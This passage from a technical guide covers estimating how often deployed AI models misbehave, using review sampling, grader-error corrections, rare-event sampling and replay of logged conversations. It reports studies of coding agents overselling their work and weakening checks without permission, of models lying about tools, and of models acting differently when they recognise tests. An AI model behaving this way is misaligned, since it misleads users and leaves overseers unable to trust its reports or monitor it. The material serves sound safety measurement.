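The test used 48 news articles, each summarized once by each of 20 systems, with a language model as the judge. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by sampling from these summaries, with four artificial types of user. Using the biased log alone came second, which suggests that the artificial confounding barely changed which model was best for an article. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about logs with strong hidden confounding.

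The size of the experiment mattered more than the size of the log. In one set of results with 2,000 log records, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 experimental labels and 0.0121 with 200, while CVCI had a regret of 0.0128 in both cases. Each label was informative because every summary had a quality score. For a harm that follows 5% of answers, 200 labels would include only about ten harms.

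In a separate comparison on the same task, Grounded was best at ranking the models in all 24 settings but had the lowest regret in only six, because a few of its recommendations had high regret. With 20,000 log records, adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced the average error in model values from 0.048 to 0.039 for OBS-Only but increased it from 0.084 to 0.161 for EXP-Only, because the small experiment made the correction noisy.

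The coding test used real software issues and one proposed fix from each agent. The score combined whether the fix worked with measures of its size and focus. Representation-EXP did well when the score mostly reflected size and focus, which its features captured. When working fixes counted fully, its regret was 0.04 higher than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. A safety team could make the same mistake by learning features from user satisfaction and then using them to predict harm. Most other differences between the leading methods were too small to justify choosing one over another.

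### When the output depends on more than the logged context

The theorem applies to a single response from a stateless system, which retains nothing about the user beyond the recorded context. Account-level filters violate this condition. Suppose the experiment assigns models at random but leaves the reputation filter on. Bad accounts still receive few answers, so the harm rate among answered risky requests is still 1.4%. Applying that rate to a system that answers everything gives an estimate of 280 harms instead of 1,000, the same error as in the original log. The developer has to include the reputation score in the context or bypass the filter in the experiment. Memory from earlier sessions causes a similar problem if the regenerated responses don't use it.

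The condition also fails in conversations with several turns. A user with a harmful purpose may rephrase a refused request or ask for the missing step, so that hidden purpose influences the rest of the conversation. Running a model on a stored opening message doesn't show how the user would have replied to its answer. A developer can instead assign each user a model at random and compare the total harm under each one. This comparison doesn't need regenerated outputs or the single-response assumption, but it needs enough users to observe the harm directly.

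## Measuring how often a deployed model misbehaves

A developer also needs to know how often the current model causes harm. Estimating this rate is an on-policy problem, so the model's actions need no importance weights. Labels are the difficulty, because nobody can read every conversation and the estimate has to be based on the few that someone reviews.

### Review as a second logging policy

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and an automatic monitor flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and judge 150 bad. They also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones and find none bad.

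The rule that picks conversations for review acts as a second logging policy. Its two actions are "review" and "skip", and a label exists only where it chose "review". If ρᵢ is the probability that conversation i gets a review, the incident rate is an IPS estimate:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ / ρᵢ

The sum covers the reviewed conversations, N is the number of all conversations, and gᵢ is 1 if the reviewer judged conversation i bad. ρ is 10% for flagged conversations and about 0.1% for unflagged ones, so each reviewed conversation represents 10 conversations if it was flagged and 990 if it wasn't. The 150 bad conversations, all flagged, count as 1,500, which gives a rate of 0.15%. Pooling the 2,000 reviews without weighting them would give 7.5%, fifty times as much.

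The weights are correct only if conversations are selected at random using the recorded probabilities. If reviewers also read conversations that users complained about, or replace a dull one with a more interesting one, those probabilities no longer match the actual chances of selection. As with any propensity, the system should save each probability when it draws the conversation.

A risk score can replace the two groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. It selects each item with a probability roughly proportional to

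C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is the item's number of views and s its risk score. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1. The small constant ε gives even the safest-looking items some chance of review. The score affects only the selection and never serves as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Raising γ finds more violations but makes the weights more uneven. In simulations, values between 0.5 and 2 worked well, and precision fell sharply above that.

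### What a clean sample can rule out

The usual 95% interval for the example runs from 0.13% to 0.17%, which is far too narrow because a group whose sample contains no bad conversations adds nothing to the standard error. If 0.1% of unflagged conversations were bad, the true overall rate would be 0.25%, but a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would still contain no bad ones 37% of the time.

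A better limit comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. If a share p of conversations is bad, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n reviews with no bad cases, the 95% upper limit p on the rate is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

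For the unflagged group the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which allows up to 2,970 bad conversations that the monitor missed. With the 1,500 flagged ones, the overall rate could be as high as about 0.45%, three times the 0.15% estimate. That figure ignores random error in the flagged group. To be 95% confident in the total, the analyst can allow each group a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the overall limit to 0.54%. The developer should report this limit beside the estimate, since the unflagged conversations could account for most of the harm.

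### Dividing the reviews between the groups

It is tempting to spend the reviews where the monitor has found something, but this usually gives a worse estimate. The variance of the estimated rate is

Σₕ (Nₕ/N)² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

where group h has Nₕ conversations, nₕ reviews and a bad share pₕ. For a fixed number of reviews, the variance is lowest when nₕ is proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The unflagged group is 99 times as large as the flagged one, so it should get 73% of the reviews even if only 0.01% of its conversations are bad, and 90% if 0.1% are.

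The table shows three ways to divide 2,000 reviews, on the assumption that reviewers judge 15% of the flagged sample bad and none of the unflagged sample.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Margin on the flagged part, in points | 95% upper limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.54% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.05 | 0.40% |

Reading more flagged conversations is still useful for other purposes, such as finding incidents to fix. Meta samples more heavily in the parts of its service where people see violations more often, which narrows its published ranges, but it still needs very large samples for the rarest violations. If the rate stayed the same, combining twelve clean monthly samples of 1,000 would lower the limit for unflagged conversations to 0.025%.

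Dividing reviews unequally between groups helps less when the groups differ less. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines groups that differ in how well a model predicts the human rating. Giving more reviews to the group with poor predictions reduced the total number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In the example, the monitor's mistakes cost precision but cause no bias, because people label a sample from both groups. Many developers instead have a language model grade every conversation and report the share it calls bad. That share depends on the grader's sensitivity s, the probability that it recognises a bad conversation, and on its false-positive rate f, the probability that it calls a harmless one bad. Specificity is 1 − f. If the true rate is v, the measured rate m is

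m = s v + f (1 − v)

Solving for v gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

v = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader flags 0.2% of conversations as bad, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate is (0.2% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.125%. Out of 1,000,000 conversations, the grader correctly flags about 1,000 bad ones, misses about 250 and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones. If the specificity were only 99.8%, false positives alone would produce the 0.2%, and the true rate could be zero.

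It takes many labels to tell these two specificities apart. By the rule of three, a grader that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − v)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + v² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

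The number of graded conversations is n, and people have labelled a further n₀ harmless and n₁ bad conversations to measure the grader's errors. With n = 1,000,000, n₀ = 5,000 and n₁ = 200, the 95% interval for the misbehaviour rate is roughly 0.01% to 0.24%. About 98% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate. The best split of the labels in this example is about 60 harmless conversations for every bad one.

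The same formula shows when to leave the grader out. If people label a random sample of conversations, they can either use the labels to correct the grader or just count the conversations labeled bad. In this example, the corrected estimate has 1.5 times the variance of the simple count, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of conversations. Lee and colleagues compared seven model graders with human votes on Chatbot Arena and found that counting the votes was more precise than correcting any of the graders. Correction did better on an easier benchmark.

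The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if harm becomes more or less common, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. But it requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the log as in the labelled set. This is doubtful if the bad examples all came from flagged conversations, which may be unusually easy to grade. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the grader's errors on a sample drawn with the same recorded probabilities as the main sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the labelled responses and the ones being measured.

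Examples of misbehaviour are also hard to collect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations, so its estimates of sensitivity had wide intervals. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled records per version to correct a comparison between two versions of a test. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

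Review errors distort the estimate most where the weights are large. If the reviewers in the first example wrongly marked one of the 1,000 unflagged conversations as misbehavior, that mistake would count as 990 incidents and raise the estimate from 0.15% to 0.25%. A second person should check every conversation in the unflagged sample that is marked as misbehavior. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, it grades the same items again and sends the ones that most influence the rate to experts.

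### Coding agents in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) applied a model grader to about 8,600 real sessions. The sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection from open-source developers, and from Transluce's own work. Zhang measured overselling, which means presenting the work to the user as better than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. The study also measured monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

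Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions with a detailed rubric for each behaviour. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the severe cases. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it.

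| Behaviour | Source | Sessions | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

These rates come from the grader's verdicts and aren't corrected for its sensitivity and specificity. The second model could remove false positives among the severe cases, but it couldn't find cases the first had missed. Transluce also counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and found that misleading omissions were hard to detect. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. With the grader from the earlier example, a measured 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 2.3%.

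The grader found monitor evasion in only 0.7% of Transluce's own sessions, so its false-positive rate there can't be much above 0.7%. False positives at that rate would explain little of the 14.7% in SWE-chat, unless the grader makes more mistakes on that kind of session.

A single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total, perhaps because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review that an agent could break. If those sessions had been clean, the rate would have been about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. The standard error of the 1.9% is 0.2 percentage points if every session is treated as independent, but about 0.8 points in a rough calculation that uses the number of cases per user and treats users as independent instead.

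*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both such clusters and grader error at once. It used a model to compare pairs of reviews of scientific papers. It then repeatedly resampled whole papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculated the corrected rate. A developer could do the same by resampling users instead of papers.

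The rates also depend on who used which model and for what. The grader found overselling in 62% of the 37 SWE-chat sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of the 46 with Claude Opus 4.7, but these samples are small and users had chosen the models themselves. Transluce warns that these comparisons are unreliable, and that a fair one would give every model the same tasks.

### Harms too rare to observe

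Some harms are so rare that even grading every conversation would find few or none. An analyst with access to the model can instead take a prompt from the log, generate many responses to it, and estimate the probability v that a response is harmful. But direct sampling needs about 100/v responses to get a standard error of 10% of v, which is a million responses if v is one in 10,000 and 100 billion if v is one in a billion.

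Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing responses from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which harm is more common. The deployed model π is now the target policy, and the proposal is a logging policy that the analyst gets to choose. With k responses a₁, …, a_k, the estimate is

v̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | x) / q(aᵢ | x)] gᵢ

where gᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful. The estimate is unbiased if there is overlap for the harmful responses.

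Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the proposal makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Then 10% of the proposal's responses are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 harmful responses, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The standard error would be 13% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need over 500,000 responses to be as precise.

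Real proposal distributions raise the probability of some harmful responses more than others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on five small open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. It matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. After 10,000 random responses to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

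Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(v̂) = (v² / k) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, and χ² is the variance of the harmful responses' weights divided by the square of their average weight. The first part falls as the proposal produces harmful responses more often. The second part grows if the proposal mostly produces a few kinds of harm and rarely produces the others.

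Harms that the proposal neglects are dangerous because the sample usually contains no sign of them. Suppose the harm in the example comes equally from two kinds of response, and the proposal makes the first kind common but leaves the second as rare as before. About 97.5% of samples of 500 will contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the other 2.5%, a single response with a weight of about 1 will push the estimate to about 20 times the true value. In a typical sample, the weights of the harmful responses will be almost equal, which is why Yang and colleagues warn that effective sample size can't show that the proposal covers harms that never appeared.

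They tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two small models. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their most verifiable tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computing used to train the proposal. With 128 responses, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Most of the events were appearances of particular words, chosen because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for complex failures such as an agent deleting a database. Training also made the method less efficient than direct sampling for more common events. For a sequence of three words with a probability of 0.26%, it needed 96 responses instead of 1,156 but used about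 60 times as much computing overall.

An alternative samples only from the real model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies responses in the rare, suspicious groups and drops some from the common ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 100 unfinished responses look suspicious, the method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If 10 of those copies and no other responses end in harm, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

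With 1,024 responses per estimate from Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's average estimates for three categories of harm were 14% to 26% away from a reference based on 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129% in the same test. For a rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, the new method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and single estimates were typically off by more than the probability itself.

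Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer broadens the definition of harm and reuses the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the original definition. Most versions of the new method were within about 2%. A developer who expects to revise the definition should therefore keep samples from the real model or be ready to build a new proposal.

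None of these methods corrects the grader's errors. If the true probability of misbehavior is one in 10,000 and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate will settle at about 0.108%, almost 11 times the true value. For harms this rare, people need to check the responses that contribute most to the estimate.

An incident rate also has to account for the range of prompts users send. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of misbehavior by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer can estimate the overall rate by averaging the probabilities for a random sample of logged prompts, but the sample can miss rare prompts, just as it can miss rare responses. If all the harm comes from one prompt in 10,000, a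 random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time.

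## Predicting a new model's behaviour by replaying logged conversations

Before a release, a developer has many logged conversations with the old model and none with the new one. Replay gives the new model the start of a logged conversation, known as the prefix, and records what it writes next. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company now uses replay, which it calls deployment simulation, in its pre-release safety reviews. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in full and tests it on four models in the GPT-5 series.

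### The procedure

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each kind. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
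5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and report how close the forecast came.

The last step tests the forecast but not the grader. If a grader misses a fifth of the bad responses both before and after release, the forecast can match the outcome exactly even though both figures are a fifth too low.

### Fresh responses, old prefixes

Let h be a prefix, g(h, a) the average label for response a to it, and d_π(h) the share of all turns in which a conversation with model π has reached h. The new model's misbehaviour rate in use is

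V(π) = Σₕ d_π(h) Σₐ π(a | h) g(h, a)

Replay estimates something slightly different:

V_replay = Σₕ d_π₀(h) Σₐ π(a | h) g(h, a)

The new model writes the last response, so that response needs no importance weight, recorded propensity or overlap. But the prefixes still come from conversations with the old model. An exact correction would weight each prefix h by the visit ratio d_π(h) / d_π₀(h), which replay in effect sets to 1. For full conversations, this ratio is again the product of per-turn importance weights.

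In the earlier example of risky conversations, replay makes the same error as treating every turn as a separate decision. It gives 1,200 harms instead of 2,000, because the log contains 22,000 user messages and the answer-everything policy would receive 30,000. The error is proportionally smaller in the rate per turn, which is how Williams and colleagues report their results. Replay gives a rate of 1,200 / 22,000, or 5.5%, and the true rate is 2,000 / 30,000, or 6.7%. A developer who multiplies the replayed rate by the old number of turns will therefore understate total harm by a larger proportion than the replayed rate understates the true rate.

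Old prefixes also contain the old model's responses. If a conversation already includes two refusals, a new model may continue the pattern and refuse a third time, even if it would have answered the first request. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response per prefix. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The data and the baselines

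The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

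A model grader checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, and is available for only nine of the content categories.

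### Which way will each behaviour change?

Nine categories have forecasts from both replay and difficult prompts, which gives 27 changes to predict across the three releases after GPT-5. In 13 of these, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay forecasts had the right direction for 12 of these 13 large changes, and forecasts from difficult prompts for 7. Over all 27 changes, replay was right for 20 and difficult prompts for 16. When Williams and colleagues included every category, replay was right for 84% of the large changes.

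The gap between 12 and 7 is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the comparison was a tie. Replay got all three right, but the rates were so low that each success depended on a difference of about one case, such as two flagged responses in 200,000 instead of one.

### How close were the rates?

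OpenAI reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three releases, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this partly reflects the fact that some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change, with a median error of about 1.5 times for both.

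The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses. Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
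| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common, 21 times the predicted rate.

The formal comparison scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the outcome, with K flagged responses out of N:

−(1/N) [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

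Lower scores are better. In 11 of 20 categories, replay scored better than assuming no change, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study found no overall gain. Large errors in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed replay's success in predicting lies about tools.

Replay had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours replay in the first group, where assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories will change. Replay is still worth running even if its average score is no better, because assuming no change can never reveal a new danger.

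### How the forecasts changed

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and tests, revised the predictions once, and later corrected the analysis. The table shows the number of categories in which replay scored better and the p-value for the average score.

| Version | Timing | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
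| Revised | 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected | After the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The revision followed improvements to the simulation. The later corrections fixed two errors that had favoured replay. A programming error had made the difficult-prompt forecasts worse than they should have been. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much too low.

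The test against difficult prompts has a final p-value of 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05. The authors don't call it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The corrections were right, but a registered test protects against hindsight only if the analysis is fixed beforehand. The p-value is also fragile. It measures how often the average would favour replay at least this much if each category's difference were equally likely to go either way. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them were at least as favourable. Two more would have put the p-value above 0.05. The only forecasts made entirely before release, those of 6 March, didn't clearly beat either baseline.

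### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can fail because the new model's conversations differ from the old ones, which is prefix shift, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. With r(X → Y) for the rate when model X responds to prefixes from model Y, and r(X) for the rate in real use,

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

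In the first factor on the right, only the prefixes change, so it measures prefix shift. The second compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 with real use of the same model, so it measures faults in the simulated environment. The two can offset each other, for example if old prefixes double a rate and the simulated environment halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The authors suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the product's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

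The small prefix error is encouraging, but it comes from two similar models released a few months apart. A model with new tools, or one that people trust with different work, could change the conversations much more. In a typical category, rates also varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though system prompt changes may explain some of this. The paper suggests taking prefixes from the most recent weeks instead of the old model's whole deployment.

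### How rare can a new behaviour be?

After the release, an automated audit searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the list, and found none. To say what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 such behaviours. Allowing a 5% chance of missing any of them leaves 0.5% for each:

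P(fewer than 10 cases in N conversations) ≤ 0.05 / 10

With N = 700,000, this holds when the expected number of cases is about 20, or 0.003% of conversations. A rate of 10 in 700,000 would be too low, because the behaviour would then appear fewer than 10 times in almost half of samples.

The same rule applied to a replay of 200,000 responses gives 0.01%, so an audit before release is less sensitive than the later one. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

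There is little evidence so far for the assumption that the audit notices every misbehaviour with 10 cases. The only new misbehaviour known to OpenAI in this period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. According to a retrospective test, the audit would have found it before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common. Finding rarer dangers requires the rare-event methods or deliberate attacks on the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

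### Agents and their tools

An agent's response to one message may involve hundreds of commands, each depending on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the replay is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model make up the tools' replies, instead of training a special model of the environment. The simulating model could look at four things:

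- the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same result
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed copy where it could run commands
- a database of real commands and replies from other conversations
- read-only versions of network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using its coding agent, all with a full record of the code. They gave a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, its misbehaviour rates were also close to those in real use. Simulated runs with GPT-5.5 showed more misbehaviour in most categories.

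A realistic reply can still be wrong. "All tests passed" and "three tests failed" look equally plausible to a judge, but only the second gives an agent a failure to hide. The aids help least when the new model does something the old one never tried, because the original run contains no similar command.

Sampling one response per prefix may be too short a test for the most autonomous agents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported pausing internal use of a long-running model after several incidents. It concluded that evaluations should match real runs in length as well as content, and that monitors should assess where a whole sequence of actions is heading.

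### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and by using monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or overseen.

| Sign | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
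|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The model could recognise traditional tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution". Real prefixes mostly lack these features. In replay, though, the model mentioned being tested less than half as often as in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because real tools sometimes fail in odd ways, which makes a model suspicious. If so, the replay left out some of the situations in which agents misbehave.

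### The gap between evaluation and production

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested.

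In one experiment, agents' results seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they knew it was a test. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong one made the results substantially worse. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would normally follow.

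Other models may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models, in one added sentence, that a task designed to tempt them into cheating belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and the added sentence hinted at the test's purpose, so the result doesn't directly contradict Hsu and Arnesen. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices were better or worse.

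The gap can go in either direction and depends on the model, so a developer can't correct test results by a fixed amount. Replay largely avoids this problem for the kinds of conversation it covers, but the evidence that models don't detect replay comes from GPT-5.2, and later models may be better at detecting it.

### What users bring from earlier sessions

A deployed assistant's input may include memories of earlier sessions and the user's standing instructions as well as the conversation's text. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people use their own accounts to ask ChatGPT and Gemini preset questions, and compared the answers with those from stateless systems. The same model could give markedly different answers to the same question.

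Replay restores the current conversation, so it is closer to real use than a stateless test, but it omits personal context unless the developer logged that too. In the earlier example, 2.5% of brief answers and 15% of detailed ones are harmful. If memories of past sessions made the new assistant give detailed answers 80% of the time instead of 50%, its rate of harmful answers would be 12.5%, but a replay without those memories would still show 8.75%.

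Protecting privacy can widen this gap. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and a model may respond differently to a request that no longer mentions where the user works. Developers could measure this effect by running same-model replay inside their own systems on a sample of conversations with their full context.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

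Outside researchers have no access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its makers gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. When 100,000 of these conversations were replayed with each of three models, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private prefixes. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

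*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts covered behaviours whose rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations never did it. An auditor could use such forecasts to find out which problems are common, but the forecasts are too imprecise to show that a rate is below a safety limit.

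For six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, the errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This isn't surprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. SWE-chat, the public set of coding sessions that Transluce studied, may be a better source of prefixes for coding agents, but an auditor would have to reconstruct the code and tools for each session.

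Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone doesn't show whether the model was uncertain.

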